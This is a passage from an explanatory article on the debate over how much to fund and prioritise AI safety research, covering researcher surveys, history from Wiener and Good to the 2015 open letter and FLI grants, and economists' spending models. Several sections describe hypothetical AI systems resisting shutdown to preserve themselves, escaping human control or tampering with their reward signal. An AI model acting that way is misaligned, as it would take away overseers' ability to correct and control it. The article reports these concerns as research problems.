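# The dispute over funding and prioritising AI safety research

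## What the dispute is about

AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. Since the 2000s, researchers, donors, companies and governments have disagreed about how much priority and money it deserves, and how soon the world will need its results. AI researchers can look united or indifferent, depending on the survey question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 70% of respondents thought society should prioritise safety research more than it did. But when respondents in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) were asked for the one thing about AI that most worried them, only 3% named existential risk. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

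The two results are compatible. A researcher can worry most about fraud, think extinction is a remote risk, and still want more work on making AI systems reliable. People who seem to disagree about safety research are often answering different questions or using the same words for different things.

### Terms

Definitions of AI safety research differ mainly in how many kinds of harm they include. The narrowest covers only work on preventing catastrophe from very capable systems. Grace and colleagues gave their respondents a wider definition, with examples ranging from research on long-term existential risks to policy research on maximising the public benefits of AI. Some respondents saw a version that also mentioned measuring and reducing bias. Another survey of researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), described the field as work on making AI systems more robust,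 more trustworthy and better at following their operator's intentions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out a still wider agenda. It covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after deployment, and making society resilient when prevention fails. The agenda includes screening commercial DNA orders, removing child abuse images from training data, and running trials of how chatbots affect mental health.

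People in this dispute mostly contrast safety research with capabilities research, which aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more. The two can overlap. Casper and colleagues write that making AI agents (systems that act on their own) secure and reliable enables innovation as much as it improves safety, since doubts about reliability hold back adoption. Estimates of spending on safety research can differ greatly depending on whether they include such work.

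Alignment, one part of safety research, means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. The instruction should have specified a clean floor. Engineers can sometimes prove that a system meets its formal specification, but they cannot prove in the same way that the specification captures what people want, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against. The paper therefore lists control as a separate research problem, which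 is how to keep the ability to correct a system if its design turns out to be wrong once it is running.

Loss of control is the main way people expect alignment failures to become existential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems begin operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely and severe such scenarios are. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as bias, fraud, disinformation and loss of privacy.

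Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, and timelines are estimates of when it, or something like it, will arrive. AGI has no standard definition, so a claim that it is near or far means little unless the speaker says what would count. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided the term, which they associated with a small minority of researchers, and asked experts about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues set a much higher bar, asking about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. In autumn 2023, their respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but did not give the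 same chance to the automation of every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether AI safety research should get more money contains three others:

- How large is the danger, and how near?
- Would research done now reduce it?
- Who should pay for the research?

How serious the danger from AI is and how soon it might arrive are separate questions. Someone may think that AI could end in catastrophe but that the systems capable of it are a century away, or may expect very capable systems within a few years and see no reason for them to escape control. People whose main concern is present harms think the danger is already here.

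Even a large danger may not justify research today. The methods might not carry over to the systems that eventually matter, or the problem might become easier once those systems exist to be studied. The Grace survey shows that judgements of importance and urgency can differ. After reading a summary of Russell's argument, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on *today* than those other problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, notes that managing a potential loss of control could require substantial advance preparation, despite the uncertainty. The case for starting now therefore depends largely on how long the research will take, which is as hard to forecast as the arrival of AGI.

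Even if everyone agreed on both points, they would still have to settle who should pay. Companies could pay as a cost of building the technology, governments because the public bears the risk, or donors because neither of the others is doing enough. Casper and colleagues want private and public investment to rise until safety research keeps pace with capabilities, and argue that competing firms and countries often share an interest in its results. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and warn that better methods will therefore achieve little if developers lack incentives to use them.

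Donors who compare causes often judge them by importance (how large a problem is), tractability (how much extra work would help) and neglectedness (how little is being done). Considering neglectedness makes a donor's decision depend on what others fund. Funding work on a large and solvable problem may be a poor use of charitable money if companies or governments would pay for that work anyway.

### Warnings and reassurance before 2015

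The worry is nearly as old as the computer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and so must always remain open to human correction. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from the records of earlier games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener accepted that people might well be able to understand such machines in principle, but he argued that a machine works so much faster than its operators that they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished.

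Wiener also warned that a machine could do harm by following its instructions. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before anyone thought to stop it. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for winning did not match what the country really wanted. Wiener concluded that where people cannot intervene in time, they must make certain beforehand that the goal they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". This is close to the present form of the alignment problem, which became a recognised field of research more than fifty years later.

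The British statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. For Good, the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. A more famous passage comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and is quoted by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. In it, Good calls the first "ultraintelligent" machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet the paper's abstract opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Both those who want more caution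 and those who want more speed can therefore find support in Good's work.

By the early 1970s, computer scientists already disagreed about the risk from AI. According to Müller and Bostrom, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

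For decades, no organisation funded or pursued these ideas. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first goal was to speed up AI development. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose in tax filings up to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute says that by 2003 Yudkowsky had realised that aligning a smarter-than-human system with human values would be a problem in itself, and that most of its research moved to that problem. Yudkowsky's blog posts between 2006 and 2012 led to the online forum LessWrong and gave the subject an audience, largely outside university computer science. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

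In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers. AAAI asked them to address "the myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long-term future of AI. They worked in three groups, covering long-term outcomes and control, nearer-term problems, and ethics and law, and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The location recalled the 1975 meeting at which molecular biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA.

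The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes overall scepticism among the panellists about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term outcomes suggested telling the public how unlikely these were and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing, whereas the biologists of 1975 had faced a rush of discoveries and a moratorium on research.

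The panel still thought that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that its likelihood could be studied. They went further on criminal and hostile uses of AI, advising investment in defences before any evidence of such uses had appeared. The panel largely dismissed the most dramatic danger, but it supported some of the research that people worried about that danger were asking for. Horvitz and Selman report the general mood of the discussions but no votes or probabilities, so it is hard to tell how much dissent there was.

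About five years after the panel's reassurance, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of lecture slides, that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action", and that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist. Since then the sentiment of "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. Neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned, were succeeding with far more computing power and data, and companies were investing more in the field than ever before. There was still no consensus about what to do. Biologists had been able to contain dangerous experiments, but face recognition and autonomous driving would be much harder to restrict, and Selman thought it more promising to agree on safeguards within AI systems. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial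 Intelligence*, traces that long-running Stanford project back to the panel.

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. On average, respondents put the chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be an existential catastrophe at 18%, but this average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 8% among the most-cited authors in AI. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised, so the overall average probably overstates concern in the field.

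Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, lays out its argument. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not share human values. Whatever its goal, it will probably find it useful to preserve itself, improve its abilities and acquire resources. If one project pulled far enough ahead of the rest, its system might be able to impose its goals on the world. Bostrom argued that unless people chose those goals with great care, the outcome was likely to be catastrophic. He also proposed that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which is a reason to fund safety research ahead of capabilities research. Brundage found this principle hard to disagree with but of little help in choosing which technologies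 to favour.

Critics mostly disputed the step in the argument where one project pulls ahead. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, which the whole world improves together, so no single project could get far ahead of everyone else. Katja Grace, later the lead author of the 2023 survey, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably brings faster progress. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that the complexity that limits human minds might also limit machines. Brundage agreed that the book had not settled the question but thought it had shown enough to justify serious research, even if highly intelligent machines were decades away. A year after the book was published, an open letter calling for such research had gathered thousands of signatures.

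### The payers and the positions

Philanthropies fund safety research through grants to universities, non-profits and individuals. The largest such funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable models, employ their own safety researchers. Governments also run research institutes and award grants. Much of the philanthropic money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of the movement's growing focus on AI as a threat to humanity.

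Supporters of early funding want safety research well under way before the systems it is meant for exist, and some have tried to calculate how much a society should spend on it. Sceptics consider the danger too distant or too unclear to be worth funding now. Other critics would put present harms first. Others think research alone will not be enough and that AI development must slow down or stop. Some object to the funding because they think a few wealthy donors and companies distort what the field studies and concludes. These positions can overlap, and their holders can move between them. MIRI, for example, began by trying to accelerate AI, then spent most of two decades on alignment, and now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved alignment.

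## The case for funding safety research before it is needed

### The Puerto Rico conference

Supporters of early funding argue that the world may not get enough warning to learn how to control very capable AI in time. The 2009 AAAI panel saw little urgency in this argument. A conference and an open letter in January 2015 made it respectable in computer science.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit founded the year before, held the conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organising committee consisted mostly of AI researchers, including Russell, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had led the 2009 panel. Bostrom and Yudkowsky came, as did Bostrom's critic Hanson and a number of economists and lawyers. About 70 people attended, according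 to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

One of the four main sessions, titled "science or fiction?", was about the intelligence explosion. The others covered AI's economic effects, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and law and ethics. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, thought it remarkable that someone so famous would address a conference on AI ethics, long a subject for obscure academics.

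FLI invited no journalists and told participants not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission, because it wanted people to speak candidly. As a result, outsiders have little record of who disagreed with whom or whether anyone changed their mind. The letter that followed is the main public evidence of what the participants could agree on.

### The open letter

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, dated 11 January 2015, gives the letter's text and reports more than 70 initial signatories. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* puts the number at over 4,000 a week later, and the total eventually passed 11,000.

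The letter says that AI is progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge. It says the field had previously concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". It recommends more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and calls such research "both important and timely". Its strongest warning is a reference to "potential pitfalls", and it does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. It also does not name a sum of money, predict when AGI will arrive or ask anyone to slow down.

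People who agreed on little else could sign such a text. The listed signatories of the letter by Russell and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers most closely associated with the rise of deep learning. Research leaders from Google, Microsoft and IBM also signed, as did Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the chief executive of Nvidia.

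Several signatories explained what they had meant by the letter. Selman told Popular Science that an AI takeover was something people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that reach a goal in ways their designers did not expect, such as a mortgage company's software that breaks privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. He thought superintelligence was a suitable subject for "a few people". Ryan Calo, a law professor who had spoken at the conference, wanted algorithms that do not discriminate against disadvantaged people, according to Robohub's *A responsible approach to artificial intelligence* (2015). Sandberg (2015) wrote in *Artificial intelligence* that the most serious risks came from very smart future systems, but that the letter made sense even to someone who did not worry about them.

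Some news organisations nevertheless presented the letter as a warning that machines threatened humanity. This coverage alarmed Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, who said the aim had been to show that AI researchers were responsible people. The signatures are good evidence that leading researchers considered safety a legitimate subject of study, but they are very little help in estimating how many of those researchers feared a catastrophe.

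### The research agenda

The letter came with a 12-page agenda, published as the paper by Russell and colleagues on robust and beneficial AI. Much of its short-term part covers questions outside computer science, including which jobs machines will take over and in what order, whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone. Russell and colleagues note that if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than gratitude.

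The technical problems fall under four headings: verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a correct proof can still do harm if ψ was the wrong requirement, as with the robot vacuum cleaner, or if φ is false in the real world. For instance, a proof that a car will always stop in time on a dry road does not apply on ice. A robot's behaviour is harder to guarantee than that of ordinary software, which runs on a machine its programmers understand, because the robot's designers know only part of the surroundings it will act in. If the system also learns, its behaviour becomes harder still to guarantee.

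The long-term part uses the same headings for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. One problem it covers is how a system that rewrites itself could prove that a new version is safe before switching to it. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency, and a similar obstacle arises when a system tries to prove the safety of a successor that reasons the same way. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could get around this.

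Another problem is that a system may resist being switched off or given different work, since, as Bostrom had argued, almost any goal gives it a reason to preserve itself. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it does not resist such changes, and the agenda suggests looking for goals or decision procedures that would make systems corrigible.

The agenda also covers how a system could acquire human values. Writing them all down looks hopeless, because even a single body of law is far too complex to turn into a formal goal, and laws are written for people who will apply them with judgement. An alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from what they do. A different problem is that a sufficiently capable system trained by rewards might find a way to control the reward signal instead of doing the work.

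### Musk's gift and what it paid for

On 15 January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his announcement, in which he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and added that he agreed with them. In a video he spoke of outcomes from which human civilisation might not recover. Musk treated the letter as expert support for action on safety. In the same week Selman, who had helped to write it, played down the danger that worried Musk most.

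FLI invited proposals and received nearly 300. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 to the $6 million of Musk's money set aside for the first round. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the funder had concluded good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and that it wanted academics who applied to feel the effort had been worthwhile. But it found noticeably fewer very strong proposals than FLI's summary had led it to expect.

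In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 37 projects and announced awards of about $7 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the total as $6.5 million. Three projects worked on learning people's preferences from their behaviour. Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, studied how a learning system could detect situations its designers had not anticipated. A MIRI team built simplified models of systems that reason about changing themselves. Other grants funded work on autonomous weapons and the economy, and one of £1 million went to research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

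Some grants were tiny. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported a grant of $49,310, which would pay for another year of part-time work at AI Impacts, the small group that later ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the results after a year and a half. By FLI's count, the programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the agenda and helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations within effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway. Many of the three-year projects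 had average budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as safety research without taking on the field's open problems. Paper counts cannot show whether that happened. The clearest sign of wider influence was that an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and the foundation then put similar language into a call for research proposals.

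A second round in 2018 was narrower, and all ten grants listed in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) concerned AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) reports that 181 teams applied for a total of $47 million. By then many researchers were willing to do this work, or at least to describe their work in these terms. The two rounds awarded about $8.5 million, including Open Philanthropy's share. FLI had also planned to spend part of Musk's gift on meetings and outreach.

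### The argument and its premises

The case for starting early has four premises and a conclusion:

- AI that matches or surpasses people is possible.
- Its aims may not match human aims unless someone finds out how to make them match.
- Finding out will take years, perhaps decades.
- Nobody knows when such AI will arrive.
- The research should therefore start well before the systems are in sight.

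If the research takes twenty years, a society that waits until AGI is clearly ten years away will finish ten years late, unless extra money can speed up the work. Starting now would waste at most the cost of the early research if AGI turned out to be sixty years away. Supporters of early funding think finishing late would be far worse than wasting that money.

When discussing whether AGI is possible, Russell has often told the story of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be confident and wrong, though many confidently promised technologies have also failed to appear. The argument for early safety research requires only that the chance of AGI be too large to ignore, even if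 AGI is unlikely. Russell and colleagues thought few researchers would confidently deny that the chance is that large.

Selman suspected that computers might be kept from becoming great programmers or mathematicians because some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that vast extra computing power barely helps. AI systems have since become very good at programming and mathematics, so this objection is much weaker than it was in 2015.

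The premise about aims draws on the specification and shutdown problems in the agenda. In Scientific American, Russell answered two common objections to it. Some researchers said that people and machines could safely work in teams, but Russell replied that a team needs shared goals, and nobody yet knows how to give them to a machine. Others said that people could switch a dangerous system off, and Russell replied that a superintelligent machine would anticipate this.

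Russell's reply about the off switch is persuasive for a system that relentlessly pursues a fixed goal, but less so for one built to give advice or carry out limited tasks. The agenda itself also suggests that researchers might be able to design corrigible systems. So the premise holds as a claim about what could go wrong, but it does not show that most advanced systems would resist control. Even Selman, who had little fear of superintelligence, thought it reasonable to study the unexpected ways a system might reach a goal.

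The claim that solutions will take years has the least evidence. Russell thought the safety problem looked "feasible but not easy", and that there were probably decades to plan. Sandberg argued that if systems began improving themselves, there would be no time to develop careful policies. Neither estimated how long the research would take, and it is hard to see how anyone could have when so little of it existed.

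Early research also risked addressing the wrong problems. Open Philanthropy considered it premature to predict which lines of research would matter for advanced systems, and said the biggest risk of its grant was that the work would prove useless. It noticed that the 37 projects somewhat under-represented deep learning, which went on to produce the systems that people now worry about. One grantee, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's archive, expected that superintelligent systems would not use the designs of 2015. The grantee also pointed out that researchers can still take up long-term problems later, whereas work on near-term problems has to happen now or never. For a distant danger, the grantee favoured theory and building up the field over direct work on safety. These points support starting early, but mainly by training people and asking basic questions.

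Few people dispute that the arrival date of advanced AI is uncertain. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), AI scientists are experts in building systems rather than in long-range forecasting, and their predictions about AI have a mixed record at best. In Conn's report on the 2018 grants, the FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre said the necessary breakthroughs might take 50 years, or much less now that so much money and talent were going into the field.

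People disagree about how to respond to that uncertainty. Oren Etzioni, who had signed the 2015 letter, argued in 2016 that superintelligence was no threat because most experts placed it more than 25 years away, "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that a catastrophe should not be ignored just because it is far off. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Etzioni then published a constructive response and an apology.

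Russell's best-known answer to people who would wait is a comparison with aliens. In the version from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, retold by TIME, a superior civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an out-of-office reply. Waiting looks absurd in that story, but the aliens have said that they are coming and roughly when. People disagree about whether and when AGI will arrive, so the comparison will mostly persuade those who already expect it within a few decades.

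Russell and colleagues had a better argument for people who do not expect very dangerous AI. Homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and similarly, they argued, even a small chance of very dangerous AI justifies "a modest investment" in research. The comparison is imperfect because insurance pays out after a fire, while research may produce nothing useful. It also supports only a modest sum, and deciding how much more to spend requires numerical models.

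Some critics called the agenda "anti-AI", but Russell and colleagues rejected the charge. They wrote that AI will affect society more as it becomes more powerful, and that AI researchers have a duty to make that effect a good one. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who helped pay for the conference, compared AI to a rocket, which needs steering as well as acceleration. In 2015 the supporters of early safety research wanted to add it to existing AI research, and neither the letter nor the agenda required the rest of the field to stop.

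### From "timely" to "a global priority"

FLI held its next large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the 2009 panel had also met. The participants adopted 23 statements, known as the Asilomar Principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. One is that investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use. Another is that efforts to reduce "catastrophic or existential risks", which the 2015 letter had not mentioned, should be in proportion to the risks' expected impact. A signatory who thought the chance of catastrophe was tiny could accept that wording and still favour spending almost nothing. The California legislature endorsed the principles in 2018.

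Some of the early reassurance was fading by then. In The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), Selman called the new systems "very powerful" and said, "we cannot understand their impact". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) cited Russell's book as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about.

The largest change came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In July, Fortune (2023) reported that two of the three "godfathers of A.I.", Hinton and Bengio, saw the technology as a possible source of humanity's downfall. LeCun, the third, did not share this view.

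Hinton left Google that May to speak freely, and said he no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away. Bengio told the US Senate in July that he had also shortened his estimate, from decades or even centuries to between a few years and a couple of decades. Both had already endorsed safety research by signing the 2015 letter. The main change was in their view of how much time was left, and under the lead-time argument, having less time makes the research more urgent even if the danger is no greater. Russell had once told a journalist that the threat was not a "visceral fear". When the same journalist asked again about four years later, in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he said, "It feels quite a lot closer."

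In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". More than 350 people signed it, according to Gizmodo's *AI leaders sign a letter begging humanity to save the world from…themselves*. They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had all signed the 2015 letter, and James Manyika of Google, who had spoken in Puerto Rico.

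The new sentence, from 2023, was far stronger about the danger. Its signatories agreed that AI might cause extinction, which the 2015 letter had not required, so they could not easily say, as Selman had in 2015, that catastrophe was a side issue. But the sentence did not mention research, the whole subject of the earlier letter, or endorse any other remedy. It gave no probability or date, and someone could sign it while wanting more safety research, stricter regulation or a complete halt to AI development. Other open letters did propose specific remedies. One in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reports another, from October 2025, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable.

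## How much a society should spend

Economists' estimates of how much a society should spend on AI safety range from nothing to more than a fifth of national income. Homeowners who buy fire insurance know roughly what a house is worth and how often houses burn, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. Economists have tried to estimate them, while donors have mostly compared AI with other causes instead.

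### Choosing between causes

Ranking causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness doesn't determine how much to spend on each. Neglectedness matters because the first people in a field usually take the easiest and most useful problems, so an extra grant tends to achieve less in a crowded field. A cause also needs some merit on all three criteria. For example, money spent on a huge and neglected problem achieves nothing if no research could solve it.

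Holden Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the test in 2016 to explain why Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. The argument for importance was that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could do enormous damage through misuse or through an accident with a system pursuing the wrong goal. Karnofsky put the chance of such AI arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, and was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident very likely, but thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh the low probability.

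On neglectedness, Karnofsky found only a few organisations working on these risks. Most were connected to effective altruism and had few links to mainstream AI research. Musk, the only private donor on a similar scale, had turned to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory. Karnofsky admitted that well-funded AI companies might eventually do all the useful work, which would make the grants unnecessary.

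Karnofsky's main doubt had long been whether the research was tractable. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and today's technical work might be irrelevant by then. Karnofsky changed his mind partly because of the chance that it would arrive within 20 years, in which case current methods would be more likely to matter. He was also swayed by a series of conversations about technical problems that researchers could already work on, such as stopping a system from tampering with its own reward signal. Even if that research produced nothing useful, funding it would train people who could do better work later.

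Karnofsky concluded that "reasonable" tractability was enough because the cause did well on the other two tests. The weak point of this method is that, if the possible harm is a global catastrophe, importance can make up for almost any doubt about whether the work will succeed. Karnofsky also worried about living in an "echo chamber" and looked for sceptics. Of 35 researchers approached, 25 talked, and most of them seemed broadly supportive, but a few prominent people whom Karnofsky expected to be highly sceptical declined. Open Philanthropy initially committed mainly senior staff time, because it could find few grants that were ready to make.

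### When the work is worth most

A donor who has chosen the cause still has to decide whether to spend now or later. In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord set out the considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, meaning that people are worse at aiming their work when the threat is further away. Someone who spends a decade on making a certain kind of AI safe may find that the danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy.

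Other kinds of work are worth more if they come early. Correcting a mistaken strategy, improving an organisation or acquiring a skill saves more effort the sooner it happens. Recruiting can also multiply the work done, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on might well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so extra people cannot compress it into the final year. The lead-time argument for early safety research depends most on this last point, and Ord was least sure how much weight to give it.

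Ord thought it plausible that research on particular risks had less than a tenth of the value in 2014 that it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times its later value. He therefore advised putting more effort into strategy and recruitment over the next decade and leaving most research on particular risks until afterwards. Some early research would still be useful for finding out whether a risk was credible and for winning academic respect.

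That decade ended in 2024. Based on the poll by Müller and Bostrom, Ord had assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. Many researchers now expect advanced AI sooner, and the systems that worry them are available to study, so Ord's reasoning favours direct research much more today than it did in 2014. But it only helps with dividing a budget between years and kinds of work, and doesn't determine how large the budget should be.

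### The price of a 1% risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones approached the budget as a government would approach spending on road safety. United States agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. The figure comes from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or the extra wages they demand for small increases. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

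Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Then:

- Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person.
- GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so this is more than a year's output.
- If the danger lies up to twenty years ahead, people can spread the cost. That makes $5,000 a year each, or a little over 5% of GDP.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Jones claims only that people have already accepted costs on this scale, not that 4% was the right amount.

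The $10 million figure is based on what people would pay to avoid very small risks. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk may not have the $100,000 needed to avoid one a hundred times larger. The $100,000 figure also assumes that the spending removes the risk completely, which no research programme can guarantee. Jones's full model deals with both problems.

### The full model

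A typical person divides income between consumption, *c*, and reducing the risk. The danger comes once, at the end of a period. The person chooses the spending that maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ)βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ is the probability of extinction, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts that later life by 1% a year. Each dollar of lost consumption hurts more than the one before, so people stop well short of spending everything. In the main version, future generations count for nothing.

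The most important part of the model is the link between spending and risk. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(Ts)

- δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. Jones's baseline is 1%.
- φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. The baseline is half.
- ξ is the share of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would remove. The baseline is half again.
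- T is the number of years until the danger comes. The baseline is 10.
- s is the share of GDP spent each year, which the model has to find.

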